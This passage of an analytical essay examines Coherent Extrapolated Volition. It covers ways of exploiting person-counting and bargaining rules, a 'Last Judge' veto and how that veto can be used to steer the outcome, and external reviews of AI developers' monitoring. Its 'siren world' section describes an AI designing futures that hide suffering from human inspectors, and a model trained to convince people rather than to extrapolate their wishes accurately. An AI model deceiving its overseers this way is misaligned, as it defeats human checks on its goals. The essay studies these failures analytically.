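Even if everyone agrees to give each living person equal weight, someone can exploit the definition of "person". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, illustrated this with a story set in 2045. Dr. Evil is losing the race to build a superintelligence, and the Singularity Institute will run CEV in a week. He can scan his brain and run it as a program, but too slowly to catch up. Instead, he makes a trillion copies of himself and gives each a slightly different experience, so that they count as separate people. Because the copies are almost identical, he can compress them into little more space than one needs. The other eight billion or so humans would then have about 0.8 per cent of the weight.

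This is the trick from the blueberry-pie dialogue, in which Zaire might divide himself in half to collect two shares. If Dr. Evil wants to rule personally, it would not help him, because each of his trillion copies would be a rival who wants the same thing. It would work very well for a man who wants a particular kind of world and doesn't mind which of his copies lives in it.

Readers suggested several ways to stop him. The AI could give less weight to minds that resemble one another, so that a trillion near-copies counted as little more than one person. But ordinary people resemble one another too, so the rule would also shift weight from a large, close-knit culture to eccentrics. The AI could instead weight minds by how much computing they do, but that would reward whoever owns the most computers.

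A cut-off date looks more promising. The AI could count only people who were alive in, say, 2000, before anyone could copy a mind. Wei Dai asked why it should not be 1900, since some groups grew much faster than others during the twentieth century, and it isn't clear why their gains are more legitimate than Dr. Evil's. The cases differ because few parents have children in order to influence a superintelligence. Still, a country with a growing population would want a later date than one with a shrinking population, so the parties would have reason to bargain over the date.

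Counting only the living also rewards anyone who kills his opponents before the count. An early cut-off date would remove that motive only if the AI also extrapolated people who had died since that date, and then the rule would no longer be to count only "the people who are still alive". Each fix makes the rule harder to exploit but less obvious, and its obviousness was the main reason for choosing it.

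### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Giving everyone equal weight can also go wrong even if nobody cheats, because CEV needs a way to settle disagreements among the people it extrapolates. In Bostrom's parliamentary model, their delegates bargain as if one vote drawn at random would decide the outcome if they failed to agree. In Cederborg's example, this would let 1 per cent of people demand the whole future by wanting a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

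The problem doesn't depend on those numbers. If a fraction f of people want a hell that is h times as bad as heaven is good, everyone else's expected value when bargaining fails is (1 − f) − fh. This is negative whenever h is greater than (1 − f)/f, which is 99 for 1 per cent of people and 999 for one person in a thousand. A smaller group therefore creates the same problem if the hell it wants is proportionally worse, and a superintelligence could probably devise one that bad.

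Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes an outcome worse than losing all one's resources. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics would rather be sure that the heretics get a lesser punishment than have a small chance of inflicting the worst one. If the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population, and the worst punishment is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, then counting heaven as 1, the heretics expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 if bargaining fails. Their delegates would therefore do better to accept a certain punishment worth −9. The fanatics prefer this deal too, so both sides vote for it and the AI punishes the other 99 per cent, even though every delegate has represented their person perfectly.

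Removing the imaginary random vote creates a different danger, because a majority would no longer have to offer the minority anything. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers AIs that obey the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing any option that would beat every other option in a two-way majority vote. If 51 per cent of people mildly prefer that the other 49 per cent suffer as much as possible, such an AI has to make them suffer. Human voters can use the same criterion fairly safely to elect officials because no official, unlike a superintelligence, can suddenly oppress half the country without sacrifice or risk.

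Other fallbacks have problems too. If failure to agree left the future empty, nobody would accept a hell to avoid it, but one person who didn't mind an empty future could block everyone else. If failure left everything as it is, the owners would have little to fear from refusing a deal and would again bargain from their present influence. The choice of fallback therefore largely determines how much each party can demand, and people who agreed on equal weight could still disagree about which fallback to use.

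Cederborg proposed that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person unless it expressed concern for that person's wellbeing or that person approved of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics, because the AI would disregard the fanatics' wish to punish them. Cederborg thinks that without some such protection, every AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, is extremely dangerous to the group's members. He concludes that nearly everyone has a decisive reason to oppose building one. If he is right, people who understood CEV would be more likely to unite against it than to agree on it.

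The rule resembles the bill of rights that Yudkowsky refused to write. A fanatic would correctly complain that the programmers had ruled against his religion before the extrapolation began, although most people would gladly accept that. A harder problem is that someone would have to decide, before the AI consulted anyone, which preferences are about Steve. A wish to have Steve tortured clearly is, but a wish to live in a country where nobody insults the prophets affects Steve only if he wants to insult them.

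## A final human veto over the extrapolated result

If a rule for combining everyone's wishes can fail as badly as it does in Cederborg's examples, it seems sensible to check what the AI will do before letting it start. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that the programmers might give this job to a Last Judge, whom they would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes and predict the resulting future. The judge would look at the prediction once and answer 1 (go ahead) or 0 (stop), but could not ask for changes.

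Yudkowsky needed some safeguard of this kind because he had refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, and he proposed this one to Rovner instead. But he was not committed to it, and he warned that a Last Judge would be hard to set up safely.

### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky held that programmers who tinkered with a running CEV would be taking over the world, but that they were not obliged to run one. He summed this up as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He argued that a person can always decline to take part in something, even after starting work on it. The programmers could therefore dismantle the AI, vote as a team on whether to do so, or leave that decision to a Last Judge.

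A human judge with a veto could reject the extrapolated result but couldn't choose a different one. Yudkowsky thought a veto would leave humanity "no worse off than before". Whether that is true depends on what happens afterward. He expected a careless project to kill everyone sooner or later, so a judge who stopped a good CEV might return people to a danger that it would have ended.

He had drawn a similar line within CEV itself. Under draft rules that he later made optional, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the wish came from people's very distant future selves. If there were an 80 per cent chance that those selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. These rules give the extrapolated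 future a veto over the present, the reverse of what a Last Judge would do.

A Last Judge acts once, before the launch, and has only a prediction to go on. People who talk about human control of AI usually want overseers who watch a system while it runs, interrupt it when necessary and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes how the company monitors its models in internal use, confines them in sandboxes and blocks some of their actions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the programmers eventually had to make their last decision, set the AI irrevocably in motion and give up any special role. After that, the judge could not take back a mistaken "yes", and people would have to rely on CEV to correct itself.

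Continuing oversight would give humans more chances to correct mistakes. But anyone who can interrupt and retrain an AI that runs the world in effect runs the world themselves, which the builders had promised not to do.

### What the past would think of the future

Yudkowsky asked what the programmers should do if the initial dynamic worked as designed but harmed people. Good intentions don't prevent mistakes, so it seems the programmers should at least look at the outcome before it takes effect. He then asked whether people of the past should have a veto over the future.

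Yudkowsky imagined showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would be horrified that federal law made every state recognize black people as people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. A Last Judge from 1800 could easily have answered 0 and vetoed that future.

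Yudkowsky was certain that something in even the best future would horrify people alive today, because its morals would have improved on theirs. If so, a judge's horror is weak evidence that the extrapolation has failed. In one hard case he gave, an extrapolated humanity might decide to let infants develop in their own way instead of growing into human adults. The judge would see the bereaved parents, read the philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this result, but he said that if he wrote down his answers to ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

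On Arbital, Yudkowsky returned to the ancient Greeks, who valued glorious deaths in battle. If they built a CEV and looked at the result, they would be horrified to find no such deaths in it and might override it. If they virtuously refused to look and had made a technical mistake, the AI might turn their world into paperclips. He called this a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, here the builders' temptation to override the result in their own favour.

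Suppose, for illustration, that the extrapolation has a 10 per cent chance of producing a bad future, and that the judge would reject 95 per cent of bad futures and 30 per cent of good ones. If the judge approves, the chance that the future is bad falls to 0.8 per cent. If the judge refuses, there is still a 74 per cent chance that the future was good. Such a judge is a valuable safeguard if the project can try again, but a refusal that ended the project would probably throw away a good future.

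Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the choice. As a general rule, he wanted programmers to trust nothing until they saw that it worked better than they did. They would launch the AI only after verifying that it was much better than they were at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly, and with its own checks in place, a human check might seem unnecessary. The programmers could test how well it found technical faults by planting known errors and counting how many it caught, but they could not test it this way on a moral error that their whole society shares, because they would not know it was an error.

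### How much influence a veto gives

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggested limiting the moral hazard by having only one person inspect the result. If that person vetoed it, the programmers would receive no other information. The volunteer might, for example, sit in a room with explosives that would go off after a veto.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if people can guess it beforehand. If they expect approval with probability p, the answer carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and about 0.47 bits when p is 90 per cent.

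The influence grows if the programmers can try again after a refusal. Yudkowsky's limit of three attempts allowed them about 1.6 bits. Sixteen attempts would allow log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and he thought the programmers should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Counting the option to reject every attempt would raise these figures to 2 bits and about 4.1 bits.

Someone with enough vetoes can steer the outcome. Suppose a programmer secretly wants a future that follows his own religion, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing one. With a single attempt, he can block other futures but cannot make the one he wants more likely. If he can keep rejecting results until he gets what he wants, he has a 27 per cent chance with three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and an 81 per cent chance with sixteen. With no limit on attempts, he will eventually succeed.

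Real attempts would all start from the same humanity, so they would not be independent, and blind repetition might help him less. He would do much better if he knew why each attempt had failed, because he could then adjust the next one. That is why the judge may reveal only the verdict. A judge who could also report which of eight faults had spoiled the future would give the programmers up to three more bits of information with each refusal.

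Because of the secrecy, if a simple bug ruined the result, the programmers would learn only that something was wrong and would have to find the bug with no other information. The explosives also give the judge a strong reason to say "yes", since the judge will die for saying "no".

Yudkowsky also thought a failed first try meant the programmers had demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy. To anyone who needed more than three tries, he said, "I don't care if you save the human species, you're still incompetent." On Arbital he gave a better reason for the limit. If a project went through a dozen definitions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

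He did allow the AI a small search of its own. If people's extrapolated wishes did not agree on anything, the AI could try extrapolating them further, or carry out the steps in one other order, stopping at the first definition that produced agreement. It would check only whether the wishes agreed, not what they were, and a Last Judge would review the answer. Programmers would find this search hard to exploit because they would have to fix its rules before anyone saw a result.

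### A vote for the contributors

A living judge has the prejudices of the present. On Arbital, Yudkowsky described another check, which extrapolated versions of the project's own contributors would carry out. The AI would produce these versions too.

He designed it for an extreme version of Rovner's worry about a selfish majority. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity is fundamentally selfish. However well the AI extrapolates them, they approve a world in which they have rights themselves but may create and hurt artificial people. They want this so strongly that the other 10 per cent, including the contributors, cannot outweigh them.

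Yudkowsky saw that this case could defeat every reason he had for sharing power. The first was fairness, but the artificial people deserve fairness too. The contributors would not betray their supporters by refusing, because in his example the selfish majority had neither supported the project nor permitted it. The contributors also could not defer to the majority's wiser selves, because their own extrapolated selves would still think the majority's were wrong.

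His procedure has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they vote yes or no on everyone's result. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would act alone and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if they approve.
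3. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

The AI also extrapolates people without any worry about the check, since that worry might lead them to change their wishes to get past it. Otherwise contributors could win concessions just by holding a veto. A funder, for example, might expect the rest of humanity to give him a continent in exchange for his approval. The contributors have to decide whether everyone's result is too horrible to allow, and they must not reject it merely because they prefer the fallback.

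These precautions fit awkwardly with the rest of CEV. The AI is supposed to find out what people would want if they knew more, but here it has to make them disregard something true and important to them.

The procedure partly restores the privilege the builders had renounced. A person who contributed nothing has no say in the check, and someone responsible for 40 per cent of the contributions has 40 per cent of the say. Yudkowsky suggested that the weights might depend on what people did, what they could have expected to accomplish, or how much they did out of what they could have done. The builders would have to choose the measure, and so decide who among them had the most power. For example, counting money given might favour a rich donor, while measuring sacrifice would favour a poor one who gave everything.

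But this power is narrow, because the contributors cannot edit anyone's wishes and the procedure can end in only three ways: the AI follows everyone's extrapolated result, follows the fallback, or shuts down. Their votes therefore give them no more influence than the programmers got from having three attempts.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky answered two possible complaints. Alice, who did not contribute, might demand that the builders be altruistic and include even the part of her that would turn on them if it had power. He replied that they would try including it first. If the result was bad enough, they would leave it out, and she could not complain, because that part of her saw nothing wrong with acting unilaterally. Someone else might say that fairness required the AI to run the fallback even if the contributors hated it. Yudkowsky replied that "Our own power may not be used against us", and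 that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret building.

These are good replies to someone who wants to exploit the project. They don't answer a generous person who agrees that the AI should leave out selfish wishes but asks why the project's funders should decide when it does so. The AI would remove the funders' ruthless impulses from the fallback, but the procedure doesn't stop those impulses from affecting how the funders vote.

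The fallback might also fail in the case Yudkowsky designed it for. Many people could treat all other humans fairly and still believe that artificial people don't matter. The AI would exclude this attitude only if its concept of "others" included artificial people. Whoever wrote the filter would have to decide beforehand whether to include them, and including them would mean writing part of the bill of rights that Yudkowsky had refused to write.

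### Futures that only look good

A veto works only if people can recognize a bad result. Stuart Armstrong, who developed the model of the AI race with Bostrom and Shulman, imagined an evil AI that must honestly carry out whichever future its human inspectors approve. It can do harm only through its design of the futures they see. The inspectors' values, questions and tricks for uncovering the truth are all far simpler than a future universe, so the AI can design a future that passes every test and hides enormous suffering where nobody will look. Armstrong called such a future a siren world.

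Armstrong's argument works without the evil AI. Siren worlds are possible futures, so a wide enough search for the future that inspectors like best could find one by accident. It could also find what he called a marketing world, which may contain no hidden evil but exists to impress. Suppose one superintelligence looks after people who are independently happy, and another keeps puppets that it can make show any feeling. An inspector who scores both worlds on how happy everyone seems will probably prefer the puppets.

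The danger grows with the size of the search. If one candidate future in a billion is a siren world, three attempts have about three chances in a billion of including one, while a search through a billion candidates has a 63 per cent chance. The inspectors would probably choose a siren world if one was there, because siren worlds are so attractive. Armstrong therefore recommended limited searches. If people considered only the futures that could follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, they would have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, to choose from. On the same assumption, the chance of including a siren world would be about 3 per cent.

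Armstrong's argument is strong against projects that search for whatever pleases the judge, but weaker against CEV, in which the AI works out one result and the judge sees it once. Yudkowsky's limit on the number of attempts also makes siren worlds less likely.

Even a single look is safe only if nobody has already selected the result for its appeal. Programmers might make such a selection unintentionally. If they trained an AI by rewarding extrapolations that they found convincing, they could produce an AI that was better at convincing people than at extrapolating them. The judge would then see a result that had already been selected, over many trials, for being convincing. Suppose the judge still approves 70 per cent of good futures, but now also approves 95 per cent of bad ones. An approved future then has a 13 per cent chance of being bad, compared with 10 per cent before anybody looked.

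Looking at the simulated future could also harm the judge. On Arbital, Yudkowsky mentioned that it might contain things that take over the mind of anyone who sees them. The programmers could protect the judge by having the AI describe the future in general terms. But a vaguer description makes it easier to miss something terrible and gives the AI more control over what the judge believes.

### Who the judge would be

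Yudkowsky supposed that the programmers would appoint the judge. This is slightly awkward, because he had refused to let them pick wise and kind people to have a greater say in CEV. A judge has less power than a favoured voter, but the judge's tastes still determine which futures the project rejects. Someone who would accept anything would be no safeguard, and someone intolerant might reject a future for failing to meet the standards of the past.

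A panel of three judges might do better than one. If each were as reliable as the judge in the first numerical example and they decided by majority, they would approve 78 per cent of good futures, up from 70, and 0.7 per cent of bad ones, down from 5. If any one of them could block the result, they would approve 34 per cent of good futures. These figures assume that the judges err independently, which is doubtful. Three Americans in 1800 would mostly have been horrified by the same things, so adding more of them would not have helped much.

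The programmers could recruit judges from different cultures or let the public elect them, which would also give people outside the project some say. But a public vote on the result itself would reveal to everyone what CEV had concluded. Groups who disliked the conclusion would then know what to fight, and the builders had hoped nobody would know the conclusion in advance.

### Why a judge cannot replace a good goal

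Even a judge whom everyone trusted might not provide much safety. Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, considers a version in which the AI extrapolates a person and gives the extrapolated person the off switch. He describes three simple ways this could fail. The switch might not work. Reckless people who were sure they had found the objectively correct goal might remove it. Or sensible people might disable it because the judge kept refusing. They could reasonably suspect the judge was faulty, and might fear that a rival was about to launch something worse.

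An ordinary human judge's refusal would also achieve little if the people in charge of the AI felt that they could not wait. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, argue that people might feel rushed even if they had shut down every rival project. A coalition of governments might launch its AI before an election in one of its countries, or before the coalition fell apart. A majority whose values were losing support might act while it still could.

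In a longer argument, Cederborg supposes that the switch works perfectly. The programmers want to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they are wrong about what sort of thing a human mind is. The AI therefore extrapolates something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. This being understands the mistake, but it knows that it did not come from a human and feels uncomfortable about interfering with a project that humans began, so it approves the launch of an AI that will hurt Steve. Steve doesn't understand what has gone wrong, so he doesn't object. The AI doesn't object either, because its goal comes from the programmers' definitions, including their mistakes.

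Cederborg argues that the programmers could not prevent this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the method that produced him. The requirement would favour someone like Dave, who approves of any method that produces Dave. It would also exclude minds that had noticed a flaw in the method. If the programmers had built the same flaw into the AI's main goal, those minds would have been the ones to use the veto.

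A living human judge avoids these problems because the AI does not have to extrapolate one. The proposal to pick a dictator at random if bargaining failed shows how such a judge could help. Cederborg and Chi point out that its danger went unnoticed for many years, so a judge who read only the rules would probably have approved them. But a judge who saw the predicted result, with a few fanatics punishing everyone else, could have refused it without understanding bargaining theory. Human judges are likely to be most useful against disasters that anyone would recognise, and least useful when the result is subtle, strange or disguised.

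Cederborg also considers Bill, one of billions of people with no connection to the judge. A veto might save Bill from an AI that malfunctions. But it might also help the programmers keep trying until they built exactly the AI they intended, and if its goal was bad for Bill, their success would leave him worse off. Cederborg compares the veto to brakes that save a driver from crashing and so let him reach a place where something far worse happens.

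He argues that programmers cannot put off the question of what the AI should aim for by relying on a judge to catch their mistakes, not that an AI should have no judge. A seatbelt is useful, but it becomes dangerous if the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless. Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he offered the Last Judge as an extra check on CEV and said he did not plan to trust anything blindly. The argument is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's reply to Rovner, in which the judge was the main protection against a cruel majority.

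### Whether anyone could give an informed yes

Recent reviews of Anthropic's models give some idea of what a judge would need to know, although they concern a much easier question. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe because they pursued aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it built larger ones.

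METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

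An AI able to run CEV would have the power to destroy everyone, so a Last Judge could not approve it on the ground that it was too weak to do much harm. The judge would have to rely on the AI's goals and the programmers' safeguards, and the reviewers could not vouch for either.

Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR saw much more of the company's data for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers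 at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of this evidence, which had several plausible explanations.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It adds that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So even evaluators with unusual access could not confidently say whether existing models had crossed a threshold their developer had set in advance. A Last Judge would have to assess a future nobody had seen, without any such threshold to measure it against.

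The public has to take much of METR's judgement on trust, and would have to trust a Last Judge even more. The reasons for secrecy differ. Arbital's rule would stop the builders from learning what the judge saw and exploiting it, while Anthropic's redactions stopped outsiders from learning what the builders knew. A project that did both would give the public only a single-digit verdict, and no way to tell whether the judge had seen enough to justify it.

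Nobody could give an informed "yes" to a superintelligence with the methods available in 2026. An informed "no" requires much less, because a judge can refuse on the ground that the case for approval is too weak. A judge who followed Yudkowsky's rule of trusting nothing without seeing that it worked better than people do would have to answer 0 until someone found a better way to check.

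## Declining to act as a choice about the future

A Last Judge who refuses leaves the world as it was. The builders' fourth answer was that leaving the world alone when you have the power to change it is also a choice about its future. Yudkowsky argued this in *Not Taking Over the World*, a post of 15 December 2008 included in his and Hanson's collection. Replying to Hanson's accusation, he asked how you would avoid taking over the world if someone handed you unlimited power.

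### The unlimited-power question

Yudkowsky argued that someone with unlimited power who took the obvious course and did nothing, which he called the null action, would have become a malevolent God. His argument follows a puzzle that later writers attribute to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. A God who wants to prevent evil but can't is not all-powerful, and a God who can prevent it but won't is malevolent. The second case applies here because someone with unlimited power is able to prevent evil.

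Yudkowsky also quoted the AI researcher Peter Norvig: "Refusing to bet is like refusing to allow time to pass." The line comes from the textbook Norvig wrote with Stuart Russell, in which they measured a person's beliefs by the bets the person would accept. To the objection that someone might refuse to bet at all, they replied that everyone is betting all the time, because whatever people do or fail to do, the result depends on facts they are unsure of. Yudkowsky applied this to power, asking whether someone who refused to act had not "condemned the dying to death".

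He made the power unlimited to take away excuses. People with ordinary power can say they had to do something, or that they wanted to help and couldn't. A ruler with enemies can say he must watch them in case they rebel. With unlimited power he wouldn't need to, and if he watched them anyway, he would just be a tyrant who enjoyed it. The power is also perfectly precise, so nobody can blame side effects. A legal system may have to let "Fred the Deranged" give himself electric shocks all day, because it can't protect everyone's liberty without protecting his. Someone with unlimited power could protect the rights of everyone except Fred.

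The builders of an AI would also lose their excuses for not helping. They couldn't say that every intelligent being pursues its own interests and that their AI was now humanity's trading partner, because they could have built a machine with no feelings or interests. Yudkowsky even imagined removing the limits of physics. He had once thought a mind should become as intelligent as possible as fast as possible, but with infinite computing power it could always grow further, so he had to ask what rate of growth would be good for it. He thought the only remaining excuse for not helping was that you shouldn't help, "which is harder to establish". People who leave the decision to others are also responsible for that choice, and he wanted them to explain how it differs from doing nothing.

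Yudkowsky qualified the argument. He asked whether the person who does nothing is responsible for every later sin, and answered, "Well, yes and no." Murderers would still be responsible for their murders. If someone abstained for fear of destroying the world, Yudkowsky would sigh and say, "If that is so, then you did the right thing." He also conceded that applying "taking over the world" to someone who does nothing stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning. A few days earlier, he had dismissed the idea that "I choose not to control you" is a form of control. His considered claim was only that there are better things to do with unlimited power than nothing.

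Whether self-distrust is a good enough reason to abstain depends on what would happen if you did. Let good use of the power be worth 1, misuse −k, and the future if you abstain n. If p is your chance of using the power well, acting has the higher expected value when p is greater than (k + n)/(k + 1). If misuse is nine times as bad as good use is good, and the future if you abstain is worth 0, you should act only if you are more than 90 per cent sure of yourself. If that future is nearly as bad as misuse, say −8, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. So the case for acting is much stronger if you expect a catastrophe than if you only see room for improvement.

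### Hanson's answer

Hanson had said that he would grab the ring of power if someone worse was about to take it. Yudkowsky told him that this was not the question, because the ring had "already been handed to" him. Hanson's plan for using it was to think very carefully and work out whom to ask for advice. Yudkowsky called this an evasion and asked what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen acquired the ring and made him an adviser. Hanson said he would advise "no sudden moves". He said he couldn't know what he would conclude after careful thought, or he wouldn't need to do the thinking.

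The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's caution was a virtue and admitted that he had long avoided the question himself. He had since come to think it suspicious to plan a machine that would reliably answer a question you have no idea how to begin answering yourself.

Hanson's advice amounts to taking the null action for now, and it is better than Yudkowsky acknowledged, because someone who waits can still act later, whereas a mistake may be permanent. One reader correctly objected that a person with unlimited power could undo anything and so had no reason to be careful, but no real AI would give its owners such power.

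Waiting also does harm. *So you've taken over the world* describes a less magical case, in which you run an AI project that is a few weeks ahead of its competitors. To avoid an estimated 25 per cent chance of everyone dying, you cripple their research with cyberattacks, and some months later you control the world. If you rush to give up power, you may make mistakes that many people regret, but each day you keep it adds to the harm you did by seizing it. Good advice is hard to get, because people who are afraid of you have a reason to tell you what you want to hear. The essay recommends that on the first day you choose a council of people you admire and arrange for them to take charge within a month unless you amend the plan, because otherwise the future could depend on you not having a stroke.

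### Consequences, responsibility and entitlement

The builders' answer combines three claims that need separate support:

1. Someone who has the power to change the world and does nothing affects what happens.
2. That person is responsible for what happens as a result.
3. That person is therefore entitled to use the power.

Norvig's line supports the claim about consequences, which hardly anyone would dispute. The puzzle about God concerns responsibility. Neither shows that anyone has a right to act, and Yudkowsky did not claim that either does. But the builders needed to show they had such a right to answer the charge that they were taking a power nobody had given them.

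The case for responsibility is strongest when helping requires no sacrifice. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. You ought to wade in, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer concluded that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone with unlimited power could prevent it without sacrificing anything at all.

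James Rachels went further in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He described two men, each of whom will inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that letting someone die is not in itself better than killing.

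Philippa Foot had defended the opposite view in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She thought there was something wrong with people who let others in poor countries starve, but that sending the starving poisoned food would be worse. She also imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who could not be moved. Foot thought the staff must not make the gas, even though five people would die instead of one, because the duty not to injure people is normally stricter than the duty to help them.

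Warren Quinn gave a reason for this in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (1989). Rescuers may leave one person to drown in order to save five others, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the road to reach the five. Quinn argued that people's bodies and lives would not be their own if others could take them whenever the total benefit was large enough. He also counted inaction as doing harm when someone lets a thing run its course because he wants the harmful result. By this test, a man who withholds a cure so that a disease will kill his rivals does harm, while a man who holds back because he distrusts himself only allows it.

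Even if Singer and Rachels are right about responsibility, it does not follow that the person responsible may do whatever seems best. The passer-by must pull the child out of the pond but gains no right to decide how the child grows up. On Foot's and Quinn's view, the duty to help ends where helping would wrong someone else. Someone who rejects their distinction between doing and allowing harm, and judges acts only by their results, can more easily argue that responsibility entitles a person to do what seems best. They must still consider the chance of being mistaken, which is the reason for abstaining that Yudkowsky accepted.

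Someone who could use the power with perfect precision could cure everyone who asked and leave everyone else alone, and few people would call that taking over the world. But he could not claim that he had to force anything on people who didn't want it. Yudkowsky's question is therefore a good reason to help people who want help, but not to remake the world against their wishes.

Many uses fall between these. One of the post's first readers pointed out that giving each individual whatever they want would destroy every collectivist and traditional way of life, and that people who valued those ways of life would curse whoever did it. The critic on Arbital who proposed rival ways of counting people's wishes imagined being made dictator of the world, and thought people could justifiably object both to sharing out all resources equally and to doing nothing. So someone who holds the power may wrong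 somebody whatever they do, which is a reason to be wary of acquiring it.

### Before anyone has the power

Yudkowsky's question assumes that you already have the power to help, but the Singularity Institute had to decide whether to try to get it. Singer's passer-by comes across the drowning child by accident, whereas someone who sets out to become all-powerful in order to help people is also responsible for the attempt, which might kill everyone or frighten others into building AI faster. The thought experiment rules out the excuse "I couldn't help", but someone who never acquires the power can truthfully give it. Nobody blames doctors for failing to abolish diseases if they would have had to seize power first.

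The builders could reply that somebody will soon have the power anyway. If so, declining to build would leave the world to be ruled or destroyed by somebody else's AI, rather than keep it as it is. This argument is closer to Hanson's ring on a pedestal than to Yudkowsky's own question, and it relies on a forecast of what other people will do. *AI centralization and the One Ring* gives reasons to fear a single project getting far ahead, but allows that such a lead may be inevitable, and may even be the best available option, because many projects could find it harder to keep to high safety standards.

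A project in this position has at least four options.

| Option | Who would have the most power | What has to go right | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing, alone | Whoever builds next | Other projects are careful and decent | A careless project builds one anyway |
| Build an obedient AI | Its operators | They give safe orders and resist temptation | They misuse it, or somebody seizes it |
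| Build a sovereign for everyone | The AI, following its builders' starting instructions | The instructions are right first time | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Agree that nobody builds | The governments that enforce the agreement | They can detect and stop cheats | A secret project succeeds, or the ban never ends |

The effect of not building depends heavily on whether others also stop. Suppose that ten projects each have an independent 20 per cent chance of building a disastrous AI. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If one project drops out, the chance falls only to 87 per cent. If all ten stop, it falls to zero, and if all ten agree to stop but one cheats, it is 20 per cent. A project that abstains alone avoids causing a disaster itself but barely lowers the overall risk, which is why "someone else will do it" can sound like a good reason to build.

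### Who controls an obedient AI

An obedient AI could give its operators power over everyone else, even though giving it one job and then stopping looks like the modest choice. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such designs with sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of broad goals. He warned that even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could give its operator a decisive advantage that the operator might have no right to and might not use for the common good. A genie, which carries out commands, could give its owner the same advantage, whereas a sovereign that worked as Yudkowsky intended would give its builders nothing to command.

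Bostrom also doubted that obedience made an AI much safer. A genie could predict the main results of an order and ask its owner to confirm the order, but builders could give a sovereign the same kind of preview.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted something more modest still. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the Institute for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the result, explains it and lists alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but lets users ignore any route they dislike. He thought a general AI could work the same way, and that switching on an agent would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if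 its designers believed its goal was Friendly.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that people can judge a driving route because only a few things about it matter to them, such as how long it takes. A superintelligence's plan for curing a disease might have more consequences than anyone could read. The AI would have to choose which ones to report, and it would need to know what people care about to choose well. Programmers would therefore face much of the problem of Friendly AI again, and would need the same expertise to tell whether the tool was safe.

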